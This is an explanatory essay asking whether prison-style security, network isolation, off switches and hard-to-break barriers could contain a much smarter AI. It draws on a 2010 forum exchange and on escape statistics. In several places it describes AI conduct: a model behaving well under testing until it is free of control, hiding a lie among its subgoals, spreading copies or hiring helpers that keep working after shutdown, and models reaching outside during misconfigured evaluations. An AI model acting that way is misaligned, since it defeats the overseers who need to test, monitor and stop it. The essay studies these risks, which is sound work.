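# Could the methods that contain people contain a much smarter AI? Prisons, ordinary security and the role of speed

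## The argument from prisons

AI containment means limiting what an AI can access and do, whatever its aims. It matters most to people who expect superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many of them doubt that any restraint would hold such a system, because it could outthink whoever designed the restraint.

Prison guards hold prisoners who may be cleverer than they are. Outside prison, law, audits and divided authority keep capable executives and officials roughly in check, and nobody requires auditors to be more gifted than the finance directors whose books they read. A common argument is that similar methods could hold a much smarter AI, provided it arrives gradually, and that the danger lies in how fast an AI acts, copies itself and improves. The idea is old for the field, since people were already debating an "AI jail" in 2001. It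 combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

### The exchange of August 2010

Tim Tyler and a commenter called WrongBot had a short version of this dispute in *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), a page of miscellaneous comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyler was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research charity whose supporters held that a dangerous AI is much easier to build than a safe one. He answered that a program that crashes is also easier to write than one that works, yet software companies still ship working programs. WrongBot replied that those companies test their products first, and that testing an AI of unknown intentions amounts to suicide.

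Tyler then wrote that societies imprison intelligent agents all the time and usually succeed, although the prisoners may be smarter than the guards and often outnumber them. He argued that many weaker agents, some of them machines, can restrain a stronger one, and that a "totally dumb cage" is often enough. Engineers also don't have to test the whole system at once, since they can test its parts or a small version, or run it in a simulated environment where failure does little harm. He added that a project that gave up testing would almost certainly lose to its competitors.

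WrongBot accepted that prisons hold people most of the time, but asked, "how effective was the first prison?" Modern prisons reflect what jailers learned from a long history of escapes, whereas the first container for a superintelligence would have no such history behind it. Tyler denied that it would be a first prison in any meaningful sense. He said that people who could build a powerful intelligence could also build powerful guards, and that safety depends mostly on how much one is prepared to pay. But a guard as capable as the prisoner may itself need guarding.

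Vladimir Nesov raised a different objection, that an AI would have an incentive to behave as its makers expect until they no longer controlled it, and so would try to pass every test. Tyler suggested that engineers could scan the machine's "brain" to see what it was thinking. soreff, whose department wrote software for designing electronics, was doubtful because his colleagues already struggled to put enough diagnostics in their code without being overwhelmed by the output, and a lie might show up only as one subgoal among ten thousand.

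Nesov's objection weakens Tyler's case for testing far more than the case for confinement, because a wall holds a scheming prisoner as well as a sincere one. Good conduct helps a prisoner when somebody responds by granting parole or a job in the kitchen. Similarly, good test results help an AI when a developer responds by giving it more access. Developers have strong reasons to do that, since they can't make money from an AI that has no access to anything.

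The last part of the exchange concerned time. JGWeissman argued that software companies get away with imperfect products because they can patch them, but that an AI of at least general human ability would be the last program people wrote and ran unsupervised, with no patches afterwards. rwallace considered this a convention of fiction. He wrote that real technology develops "decade by painfully slow decade", and that people would arrive at intelligent machines by patching. He also held that no machine could replace human programmers until it surpassed the best of them in every relevant respect. JoshuaZ objected that rwallace had taken a controversial point for granted, because an AI that could improve itself quickly would soon move beyond anyone's control. JoshuaZ did not expect this to happen, but he wanted the assumption stated.

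Later practice has supported rwallace on one point, since developers do build AI systems by releasing, correcting and replacing them. They have done so far faster than he supposed. His remark about programmers also sets the threshold too high, because a machine that helps programmers work faster shortens the time left for patching long before it replaces anyone.

### Terms

Much of the disagreement comes from words that cover more than one thing, especially "intelligence" and "power". The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human, and quotes Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power". The definition is about what a mind can work out, while Legg's remark is about what it can make happen. A prisoner may know exactly how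 to run his business from a cell but have little power to do it without a telephone.

"Speed" can also mean three different things: how fast an AI thinks, how fast it multiplies, and how soon a better model replaces it. An AI may think quickly while only one copy of it runs, or multiply quickly while each copy works at a human pace, and we can't infer from either how soon its replacement will arrive.

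| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-tech containment | Physical, procedural and legal restraints that people already use on people, and that need no understanding of how the contained mind works | A safe that opens only when two employees turn their keys |
| Isolation | Cutting a system off from networks, machines and people except through chosen channels | An exam room where candidates hand in their phones and may speak only to the invigilator |
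| Loss of control | A state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it | The nearest likeness is an invasive weed that has spread too far for anyone to clear |
| Superintelligence | An AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field | A chess program's lead over a grandmaster, extended to law, physics, business and almost everything else |
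| Power | The ability to bring about effects in the world, as distinct from intelligence, the ability to work out how | A bank clerk can release a payment that a brilliant stranger at the counter cannot |
| Speed of action | How much an AI can think and do in a given stretch of clock time | A translation program finishes a novel while a human translator is still on the first page |
| Speed of reproduction | How quickly the number of running copies of an AI can grow | Opening a second copy of a spreadsheet takes seconds; training a second accountant takes years |
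| Speed of progress | How quickly new AI systems become more capable than earlier ones | The improvement from one year's phone camera to the next |
| Response time | The time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out | The minutes between a smoke alarm and the first water on the fire |
| Doubling time | The time in which a growing quantity doubles | Savings that earn 7 per cent a year double in about ten years |
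| Chokepoint | A step that cannot proceed without an authorization the system cannot give itself | A pharmacist hands over a controlled drug only against a doctor's prescription |
| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence: fast if it takes days or weeks, gradual if it takes years | A learner driver who becomes a racing champion within a week, or over ten seasons |

### What an AI agent physically is

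Any comparison between an AI and a prisoner depends on what is being confined. When it isn't running, a present-day AI model is a computer file. Developers produce it by training, a long computation that adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until a program using them gives useful output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the file may take up a terabyte, which fits on a handheld disk. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone with access to it can make an exact copy.

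To use the file, someone must load it onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre and often rented from another company. The chips use the weights to compute a small piece of new text from the text they are given, then the program adds that piece to the earlier text and repeats the step. One set of loaded weights can serve many users at once, in sessions that ordinarily share no information with each other. The system's memory of a task is mostly a written record that the surrounding software keeps and feeds back in. Stopping a session stops the work but doesn't change the file.

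A model becomes an agent when ordinary software connects its output to tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to open a web page, run a command, send a message or make a payment. The software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hours. The agent can do only what its tools and the accounts behind them allow, what it can get people to do by writing to them, and what flaws in the software make possible.

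Engineers have some forms of control over an AI agent that no prison has over an inmate. They can pause it in the middle of a thought, record everything it writes, return it to an earlier state, or present the same temptation a thousand times with small variations. The agent also cannot run without chips and electricity that somebody pays for. But it is harder to contain in another respect, because it exists in several places at once: in the model file, in the sessions running from that file, and in whatever those sessions have started elsewhere, so securing one does not secure the others.

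### The argument in steps

Nobody in the 2010 thread wrote out the full argument. The steps below are in order and include the conclusion people now commonly attach to it.

1. Prisons and ordinary security hold very capable people.
2. What makes them work does not depend on the jailer being smarter than the prisoner.
3. The same limits would bind an AI.
4. Gradual progress leaves people time to adjust the restraints.
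5. So what remains dangerous is speed.

Escape figures help show whether prisons can hold very capable people only if we know which prisoners they count. Most prisoners never make a serious attempt to escape, so a low overall rate is weak evidence about an inmate with money, outside allies and decades still to serve. Difficult cases like that provide most of the evidence. Ordinary security outside prison is harder to judge because undetected frauds go unrecorded. Computer security is particularly poor evidence that containment works. One participant in *Open Thread, August 2010* pointed out that programmers cannot yet specify exactly what a system will let its users do and guarantee that it will permit nothing else, which is why breaches are routinely in the news.

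Investigators can test whether the jailer's intelligence matters by looking at how each escape happened. An unlocked door or a missed head count suggests that containment depends mostly on routine and little on the cleverness of either side. Bribed or deceived officers are a bigger problem for the argument, since a smarter prisoner might well be better at bribing and deceiving. Prison statistics are also limited because all the jailers and prisoners are human, so the differences in ability between them are small compared with the gap that the word "superintelligence" implies. A restraint that works despite the small gap may or may not work despite the large one. Finding out would require examining how the restraint works and which parts of it a better thinker could exploit.

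Whether the same limits would bind an AI is mostly an engineering question, and the comparison with prisons is weakest here. Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, compared current AI systems with the Mexican drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán in prison. There was only one Guzmán, and he was behind walls, whereas companies had begun to publish model weights that anyone could copy, modify and run anonymously. The comparison does not apply to a published model, because it is not confined. It may still apply to a model whose developer keeps the weights in a few guarded data centres, depending on who can copy the weights, which machines could run them, and what the model's tools allow it to do.

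Tyler, who defended the prison argument in 2010, linked in the thread to his undated essay *Stopping Superintelligence*, in which he judged it reasonably tractable to engineer a machine that lets people switch it off. The first obstacle he listed was defining "it". People have an intuitive sense that a person ends roughly at the skin, but a machine may build other machines or hire outside help, and many of these helpers may still be working on its task after the original is switched off. Tyler's remedy was to design the machine to count its offshoots as part of its own body and shut them down too, and to keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. That might work, but it relies on the machine having the goals its designers intended. Low-tech containment appealed to people because it seemed to work regardless of what the prisoner wanted.

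Whether people have time to adjust the restraints depends on how fast AI progresses and how quickly the people in charge respond. Capability measurements record the first rate, and the second can be estimated from the months or years that companies and legislatures have taken to change a rule after something went wrong. JGWeissman and rwallace were in effect disagreeing about these two rates without having figures for either. Besides time, people need failures to learn from. Prison governors improved their walls because prisoners were caught trying to escape, or got out and left a hole that somebody could inspect. If Nesov was right that a capable AI would behave well until it no longer had to, a gradual takeoff could give people ten years without incident and teach them very little. The hopeful possibility is that weaker systems, less able to judge when to wait, will misbehave early and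 visibly, and that engineers will fix the faults in time for the stronger ones. Nobody can yet measure directly how much those early failures resemble the later ones.

The conclusion about speed does not strictly follow from the four claims before it. They support the view that people could hold a slow AI. To conclude that all the remaining danger comes from speed, one must also assume that an AI differs from a human prisoner in no other way that matters, and that greater intelligence brings little power without speed. Tyler's missing skin already counts against the first assumption, since a slow machine could hire help too. The second is close to what the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it would need evidence from cases where a slow but much cleverer party faced a well-organised, less clever one.

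The three kinds of speed also challenge different parts of the argument. An AI that acts very fast could finish what it was doing before a guard noticed, which casts doubt on the claim that a less intelligent guard is good enough. Fast reproduction defeats containment designed for a single body. Fast progress leaves less time for repairs, and the argument already assumes that progress is slow when it uses the word "gradual".

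## How prisons hold people, and how well

Prisons work because a prisoner has only one body, which is in one place at a time and can't pass through concrete. Cells and perimeter walls restrain the body directly, so they hold a mathematician as firmly as a man who cannot read, and the governor doesn't need to know what either is thinking.

Officers go round the wings several times a day and check the number of prisoners against the roll. These counts work because a prisoner who has left can't also be in his bunk. The three men who escaped from Alcatraz in 1962 had to leave dummy heads on their pillows to get past the night counts. But a count works only if the officer does it properly. The US Department of Justice's inspector general's office (DOJ OIG) described four men whose escape from a federal camp in Beaumont, Texas, went unnoticed for more than 12 hours despite three overnight counts.

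Searches work because a prisoner can do very little to a wall with his bare hands. He needs a blade, a rope or a telephone, and officers can find these because they take up space. Limits on letters, visits and calls depend on the short range of the human voice. To affect anything outside, a prisoner needs a messenger, a sheet of paper or a phone line, and he talks and writes slowly enough for an officer to follow. Prisoners usually outnumber the staff, but they have to sleep, while officers work in shifts and can call for help.

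Most prisoners also have a release date. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025), American prisons released about 453,000 sentenced prisoners in 2023 and held 1.21 million at the end of that year. Most prisoners are better off waiting than trying to escape, especially since a failed attempt adds time to their sentence and they have a limited number of years to live.

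Once a prisoner escapes, the rest of society helps to contain him. People can recognise his face, and he must eat and sleep somewhere. Bryce Peterson, a researcher who studies escapes, told CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* that escapees are usually too preoccupied with food, water, shelter and staying free to commit much violence. When the police catch a fugitive, the escape is over, because no copy of him is still at large.

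An AI agent shares few of these traits, though it depends on chips and electricity much as a fugitive depends on food.

### How many get out

Escape figures are hard to compare because "escape" can mean tunnelling under a wall or walking out of a camp with no fence. England and Wales distinguish the two. Under the definitions in the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), a prisoner escapes by breaching the perimeter of a closed prison or getting beyond the control of an escort. The escape counts if he stays free for at least 15 minutes or commits an offence before recapture. A prisoner who leaves an open prison, which has no barrier to overcome, has absconded.

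The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) records 14 escapes in the year to March 2026. The prison population at the end of that year was 87,342, according to the ministry's *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales* (2026), so the rate was about 1.6 escapes per 10,000 prisoners. All 14 prisoners escaped from escorts, and nobody broke out of a prison. Breakouts have not exceeded four in any year since 2004-05. Journeys are a small weak point, since private contractors lost one prisoner for every 54,000 trips.

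Open prisons have no wall to keep people in, and 78 people absconded from them in the same year. The rate was highest among those held for theft, at 112 absconds per 1,000 prisoners. The prison service sends people to open prisons because it trusts them not to run, so comparing open and closed prisons probably understates how much walls reduce escapes.

The United States has no central federal database of escapes, according to KXXV's *How common are prison escapes in the US*, and the available figures vary enormously depending on which escapes they count. Culp's *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (2005) found that an average of 1.4 per cent of prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, and that 88.5 per cent of escapes were from minimum security. A survey in Prison Legal News' *Prison population up escapes down* found over 15,000 escapes in 1989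 and 1990 together, but only 755 were from medium or maximum security. Federal officials told Slate for *How often do prisoners escape* (2001) that only one of more than 115,000 federal prisoners had escaped in four years, though that count presumably left out people who walked away from camps.

Recent American escape rates have to be estimated. CBS News found just over 1,100 escapes in 26 states over five years. If those states held about half of the country's state prisoners, the rate was roughly four per 10,000 prisoners a year. Montana accounted for 381 of the escapes, all but three from unsecured sites such as halfway houses. Montana has about 5,000 prisoners, so the three escapes from secured sites amount to roughly one per 10,000 a year. The Hill's *Federal prison camps see 29 inmates escape over 18 months* covers 2020 and the first half of 2021, when the federal system held about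 144,000 people.

| Place and period | What the figure includes | Escapes per 10,000 prisoners a year |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2026 | Escapes from closed prisons and escorts | 1.6 |
| England and Wales, year to March 2026 | Absconds from open conditions | 8.9 |
| United States, 1988–1998 | All escapes, mostly from minimum security | About 140 |
| 26 US states, five years | All recorded escapes | Roughly 4 |
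| Montana, the same five years | Escapes from secure sites only | Roughly 1 |
| US federal system, 2020 to mid-2021 | Walkaways from minimum-security camps | About 1.3 |

These rates are calculated over everyone in prison, including people who never had a chance to walk away. They also describe average prisoners, while a very capable AI is better compared with the prisoners governments most want to keep in.

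The United States sends some of those people to the federal supermax at Florence, Colorado, which opened in November 1994 for inmates whom officials consider too dangerous for ordinary high security. Richert, in *Obama correct no inmate has ever escaped supermax*, reported in 2009 that federal officials had confirmed that no one had escaped, and credited a $10 million perimeter fence and remote-controlled steel doors. 5280's *The 14 most notorious inmates at the ADX in Florence Colorado* still reported no escapes, and put the population at 335 men in July 2024.

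Florence's thirty years without an escape are limited evidence because the prison is small. If it had held 335 men throughout, that would come to about 10,000 prisoner-years. By a statistical rule of thumb, when an event has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Florence's record is therefore compatible with an escape rate of three per 10,000 prisoners a year, which is worse than the rate for all prisoners in England and Wales. The true rate is probably far lower, but the main evidence for that is how the prison is built, and the escape count adds less than people suppose.

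England and Wales have a similar group, called Category A, for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or the state. Two have escaped in 29 years, one in 2011-12 and one in 2012-13.

### What happens to escapees

Police recapture most people who escape. Peterson (2024), in *Catch 'em if you can*, examined 610 escapees from American prisons and jails and found that more than 91 per cent were back in custody within a year. Very few stayed free for more than a few days. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow*, a profile of another researcher in the field, puts the figure at more than 92 per cent for 611 people who escaped in 2009. The samples are so close in size that they may largely overlap, in which case the second result adds little.

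State and national records show a similar pattern. In Georgia, WABE's *Hundreds Of Georgia Inmates Escape* examined 746 cases with usable dates. Police caught more than a quarter of the escapees the same day and more than half within three days, but 27 per cent stayed out for more than a few months. Correctional Service Canada's *Escapes from Federal Custody* reports that the authorities caught everyone who escaped in the three years to 2024, 44 per cent of them within a day.

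Peterson found that police recaptured people who walked away from facilities with little security less often, and more slowly, than people who escaped from secure ones. In England and Wales, 30 of the 78 absconders were still at large after 30 days, compared with four of the 14 escapees. Nearly half of the 29 people who left American federal camps were still free when reporters counted them. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal prison escapes an issue* described unlocked doors, broken cameras and absences that went unnoticed for hours.

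Peterson told WGCU (2023) that escapees tend to stay free when nobody is looking for them. Police put much less effort into finding a shoplifter with a few months left to serve than into finding a murderer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* reports that concerted police work caught 35.1 per cent of the people whom federal courts sentenced for escape, while another 22.2 per cent were found only because police arrested them for a new crime. Publicity also helps. KXXV cites a finding that fugitives who appeared on the television programme *America's Most Wanted* were seven times as likely to be caught.

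So the high recapture rate comes from people choosing to search for someone who can't easily change what he looks like. It is weak evidence of how well a search would work for something without a face or a fixed location.

### Crime directed from inside

A prisoner who never leaves his cell can still do serious harm if he can talk to people outside. The authorities in England and Wales seized 15,375 mobile phones in the year to March 2026, more than one for every six prisoners, but nobody knows how many they missed. They also recorded 1,497 drone incidents that year.

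The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a dangerous and very rich con artist escaped federal prison* (2026) reports that Arthur Lee Cofield Jr. stole $11 million by phone from one of America's richest people while he was an inmate of what was supposed to be Georgia's toughest prison. He later moved to a minimum-security federal camp, left it in May 2026 and was still free nearly two months later. The escape took no particular talent, but the theft did, and the high-security prison had not prevented it.

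The attacks in São Paulo in May 2006 were much larger. The Primeiro Comando da Capital, or PCC, is a gang that prisoners founded in 1993, and its leaders ran much of its business by mobile phone from inside the state's prisons. That month officials moved several hundred members to a remote high-security prison, hoping to cut the leaders off. Prisoners then rebelled in more than 70 prisons at almost the same time, while gunmen outside attacked police stations, burned buses and killed more than 40 police officers, guards and other officials. Shops and schools closed, and many of the city's roughly eleven million people stayed at home. More than 500 people died in about ten days. Most were civilians, and police officers or masked gunmen shot many of them in reprisal. The gang's leader, Marcos Camacho, was in custody throughout. The violence subsided after a lawyer visited him with officials'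 help, though the state government denied making a deal.

The prison walls in São Paulo held Camacho, but the limits on his communication failed. His power came from people outside who would act on his word and from thousands of prisoners who depended on the gang for protection. Even a brilliant prisoner with a phone could not have brought the city to a standstill without followers, though an average one with Camacho's organisation might have.

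Governments know how to close this gap. According to Corrections1, inmates at Florence live in soundproof 7-by-12-foot cells and have very little contact with anyone. Guzmán, who had twice escaped from Mexican prisons, lives under the same regime. But it is expensive and harsh, and it leaves a prisoner almost nothing useful to do.

### Have prisons held very intelligent people?

Prisons have held some very intelligent people. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, had scored 167 on a childhood IQ test and entered Harvard at 16. He spent more than twenty years in the federal prison in Florence, Colorado, without escaping. His case gives the argument from prisons some support, but he was one man, and most of the inmates around him were far less gifted.

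IQ tests set the population average at 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Criminologists have repeatedly found that convicted offenders score lower on average, commonly by eight to ten points, though poor schooling accounts for part of the gap. If prisoners' scores follow the usual bell curve around an average of 92, about two in 10,000 would score above 145, compared with more than 13 in 10,000 of the general population. The prisons of England and Wales would then hold about 18 such people, spread over every level of security. The bell curve is unreliable so far from the average, so this figure is only a guide to the order of magnitude. With so few such prisoners, a low overall escape rate is almost no evidence of how well prisons hold exceptionally intelligent people.

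The criminologist James Oleson studied high-IQ offenders more directly in *Criminal Genius* (2016). He asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, many of them members of a high-IQ society, whether they had committed any of 72 offences, and compared their answers with those of 756 people with an average IQ of about 115. He then conducted 44 follow-up interviews. The high-IQ group admitted somewhat more offending, contrary to the common belief that very clever people stay out of crime. Most of the offences either group admitted had never led to a conviction.

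The volunteers described their own conduct, and some may have boasted while others kept quiet. Many of the offences were also minor. Because both groups had few convictions, the study doesn't show whether the cleverer offenders were better at avoiding them, and it provides little evidence about how such people behave in prison. It does show that prisoners are a poor sample of the people who break the law.

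Prison records are a selected sample because they cover only people whom the police caught and a court convicted. If intelligence helps offenders avoid capture and conviction, the most capable ones are missing from the records, and those who remain may be clever in ways that don't help them evade the authorities. Kaczynski, for example, sent or planted bombs for 17 years before his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in his published manifesto. Without that luck, he might never have been caught. Intelligent people also have better ways to make a living than robbery, which reduces their numbers in prison for a reason unrelated to evading capture.

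Escapees don't seem to be the most careful planners among prisoners, either. The Week's *Can prisons predict which inmates will try to escape* describes a study in which they were more likely than other inmates to call themselves impulsive, manipulative and active. When an impulsive prisoner runs through an open door, his escape reveals a lapse in security, but escape figures don't show how many patient prisoners are waiting because they think they can do better later.

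A clever escape might also be recorded as a clerical error. Prisons in England and Wales released 192 people by mistake in the year to March 2026, nearly 14 times the number who escaped. Typical causes include a misplaced warrant and a miscalculated sentence. Officials record a mistaken release as an escape if they believe the prisoner engineered it, but they have to find that out first. They are sometimes slow to notice even ordinary errors. Officials initially counted 258 mistaken releases for the previous year, then learned of another 54 after the reporting period had closed. There is no evidence that prisoners arranged many of these, but a count of known escapes would miss any disguised as errors, which a very intelligent prisoner might be especially good at.

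### A small chance, repeated

Even a very good prison will lose somebody if it holds enough people for long enough. Suppose each of 10,000 inmates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in a given year, and whether one escapes doesn't affect anyone else's chance. The probability that nobody escapes that year is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent. Over ten years it exceeds 99.99 per cent.

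To cut the annual chance to 1 per cent, the prison would need an escape rate of about one in a million per inmate a year. No existing record could demonstrate a rate that low, because by the same rule of thumb it would take about three million prisoner-years without an escape. Florence, with 335 men, would need roughly 9,000 years to accumulate them.

Real escapes are not independent. Prisoners leave in groups, and several can use the same weakness. Officials also repair a weakness once somebody has exposed it, though not always well enough. In 2023, Danelo Cavalcante climbed out of a Pennsylvania jail by a route another inmate had used before him, despite the barbed wire officials had added since. In the extreme case, if all 10,000 inmates were identical and would succeed or fail together, the chance of any escape that year would be only 1 in 10,000, but an escape would empty the prison.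 The average would still be one escapee a year, the same as if escapes were independent. Running many sessions of one AI model is closer to this extreme than a prison is, because a flaw that lets one session escape its restraints may let them all escape.

Prison systems tolerate occasional escapes because the damage is usually limited. A fugitive is one person who can't multiply, and the police will probably catch him within days. Even one fugitive can do terrible harm, though. Gonzalo Lopez, a convicted murderer who escaped from a Texas prison bus in 2022, killed a family of five during three weeks on the run. Officials still choose to accept some risk, because confinement has drawbacks too. Prisons in England and Wales granted 404,005 temporary releases in the year to March 2026, and 51 ended with a prisoner failing to return. Ministers encourage these releases because they help prisoners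 resettle, and a large study linked them to slightly less reoffending.

The Ministry of Justice's stated aim for Category A prisoners is to make escape impossible. The keepers of a superintelligence would have to meet the same standard if a single escaped system could do lasting damage or copy itself before anyone recovered it.

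## Walls, isolation and off switches

An AI agent has no body for a wall to stop, but it needs chips to run on, electricity to power them, and a link to the outside world to affect anything there. People can withhold any of these without knowing the system's goals, so controlling them is the closest equivalent to a prison wall.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to trace which failures must combine to cause an accident. In their model, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold: a superintelligence is possible, somebody builds the system that grows into one, containment fails, the designers fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. Even imperfect containment therefore helps. If it fails one time in ten and the other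 conditions stay the same, the risk is a tenth of what it would be without containment. But that has to be the failure rate against a superintelligence with dangerous goals, and nobody has a figure for it.

### The network

A fully isolated AI cannot send its model file elsewhere, log in to a bank or hire a helper, even if it knows exactly how. But someone still has to give it work and read the answers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a paper that collects arguments that AI cannot be controlled, cites the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless".

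Narrowing the remaining channel helps. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let the AI answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, the smallest unit of information, while a terabyte model file contains about eight trillion bits. At one answer a second, the AI would need about 250,000 years to spell out its own file. A narrow channel keeps the AI in, but it doesn't make the AI's advice safe, because a single false "yes" could still convince an engineer that a faulty bridge is sound.

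Network isolation is harder to maintain than concrete walls. Network staff change the settings whenever a project needs a new tool or data source, and one wrong entry can open a connection without leaving any visible gap. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that models had reached outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. People had left the connections open, much as staff at American federal prison camps had left doors unlocked.

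### The machines

Whoever controls the machines decides which programs run on them and who may log in. This limits what an escaped copy of the AI can do, because it still needs suitable chips to run on. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the restriction into the chips. Each chip would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it obeyed stated rules. The chip could also stop working outside a permitted area or after an expiry date.

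Such rules don't affect chips that lack the check. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction for shutdowns. Other companies' data centres host nearly all current AI systems, so disconnecting users or closing a data centre works. A model on somebody's own device is harder to stop, because the owner may have disabled the shutdown command or the command may not reach the device. Responsibility for the machines is also divided, since the developer, the data centre operator and the chip maker are often different companies.

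Mondaq describes a real shutdown in 2026, when the US government used an export control order to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled access for everyone. People can therefore withdraw a major AI system at short notice when its developer cooperates. This does not show that they could stop a system that resisted, and blocking customers leaves the model file in place.

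### The electricity

Chips stop without electricity, whatever program they are running. But the model can run again when the power returns, and any copies at other sites keep running. Cutting the power therefore works best when people know where the system is and it has not spread.

Even then, a shutdown may be slow. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. Officials would first have to find the hardware. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies refused to act, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues regard cutting the grid supply as a weak backstop at best. They add that current policy proposals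 concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

A British proposal addresses some of the practical work. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would require data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government has not endorsed the amendment, which would also require it to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. That would protect companies from a careless minister, but the AI could keep running during the legal challenge.

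### An off switch the machine cannot reach

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, Davis (2014) thought that switching off a dangerous machine was a much simpler problem. He wrote that any computer that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block, and that "this is very easily done, since we are building them". The builders would put a device inside the machine, beyond its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a particular signal. He suggested a small grenade as a more dramatic option. He thought the machine probably couldn't discover the details and certainly couldn't prevent the device from working.

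Davis relies on engineers being able to choose how a machine's parts connect, whereas prison governors can't design their prisoners. He is right that a computer with no means of affecting the cut-off circuit can't disable it, however intelligent the computer is. However, he was thinking of a robot or a single computer, and his device stops only the hardware it is installed in. Someone also has to decide to send the signal, and an AI that can't affect the circuit may still behave well enough that nobody wants to send it.

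Davis allowed two exceptions in *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts. People would be in trouble if they had put the AI somewhere that turning it off would do serious harm, for example in charge of a power grid that wouldn't work without it. Malicious people could also deliberately build machines that nobody could turn off. He still put the chance that autonomous AI would become one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred.

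An exception for systems that are costly to shut down may become the normal case as companies grow dependent on AI. They adopt a system because it is useful, then reorganise their work around it and stop maintaining the old method. The system can become impossible to turn off without anyone deciding that it should. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes security executive Gary Barlet, who warned that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business operations overnight. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) raises the same concern about power grids and financial systems, which are closely connected to each other.

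As businesses come to depend on an AI, turning it off becomes harder to justify, even if the switch works perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI may be about to cause £10 billion of damage, and turning it off would cost £10 million. Turning it off is worthwhile if the chance of damage exceeds 0.1 per cent. Once so many businesses rely on the AI that an outage would cost £1 billion, the chance has to exceed 10 per cent. The operator therefore needs much stronger evidence before acting, and the AI keeps running while people collect that evidence.

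Davis's partial answer in 2014 was to have conventional programs, whose behaviour engineers understand well, control power grids and nuclear weapons. Organisations could also keep a manual method in working order, as hospitals keep generators. But they would pay for it every year and benefit only in an emergency, so many will be tempted to let it lapse. The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable shows that people can tolerate the disruption of a shutdown, though these were Anthropic's latest models, so customers had probably had little time to come to depend on them.

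Malicious builders are a different problem, because they can leave the switch out. Davis considered this a matter for politics. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a technical measure, making "off" the default, would help. Chips would need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens. If the issuer stopped supplying tokens, every system that depended on them would stop, including systems nobody had located. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria that die outside the lab because they need a rare chemical.

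The tokens would be a chokepoint, and Tegmark and Omohundro imagine that a regulator might issue them to approved projects. The regulator would be an obvious target for bribery and deception, and a fault in its computers could shut down systems that people needed. A malicious builder would also look for chips that worked without tokens, so the scheme depends on control over chip manufacture.

### Barriers that do not weaken when the inmate is clever

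A lock that stops an ordinary burglar may not stop an expert. Encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, is supposed to stop both. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that anyone who wants to restrain an AI should build barriers the way cryptographers do, from problems that are hard in a technical sense. A problem is hard in this sense if every method of solving it seems to need more steps than any computer could finish. The difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it is the same however intelligent the solver is.

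A common type of encryption key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. A machine a million times faster would still need about five million years, and the defender could cancel that gain by adding 20 digits to the key, since each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys. The defender can keep this advantage with little effort as long as the attacker can only guess.

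A clever attacker will look for a better method than guessing, and mathematicians have not proved that none exists. Pebblebed acknowledges that the central conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproven. The conjecture is roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Almost all specialists believe it, but even a proof would not show that a particular code was safe, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in the cases a code uses. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could break several widely used codes, and cryptographers have since designed replacements. People trust ordinary encryption largely because human experts have failed to break it, which is good evidence, but a much smarter AI might find a method they missed.

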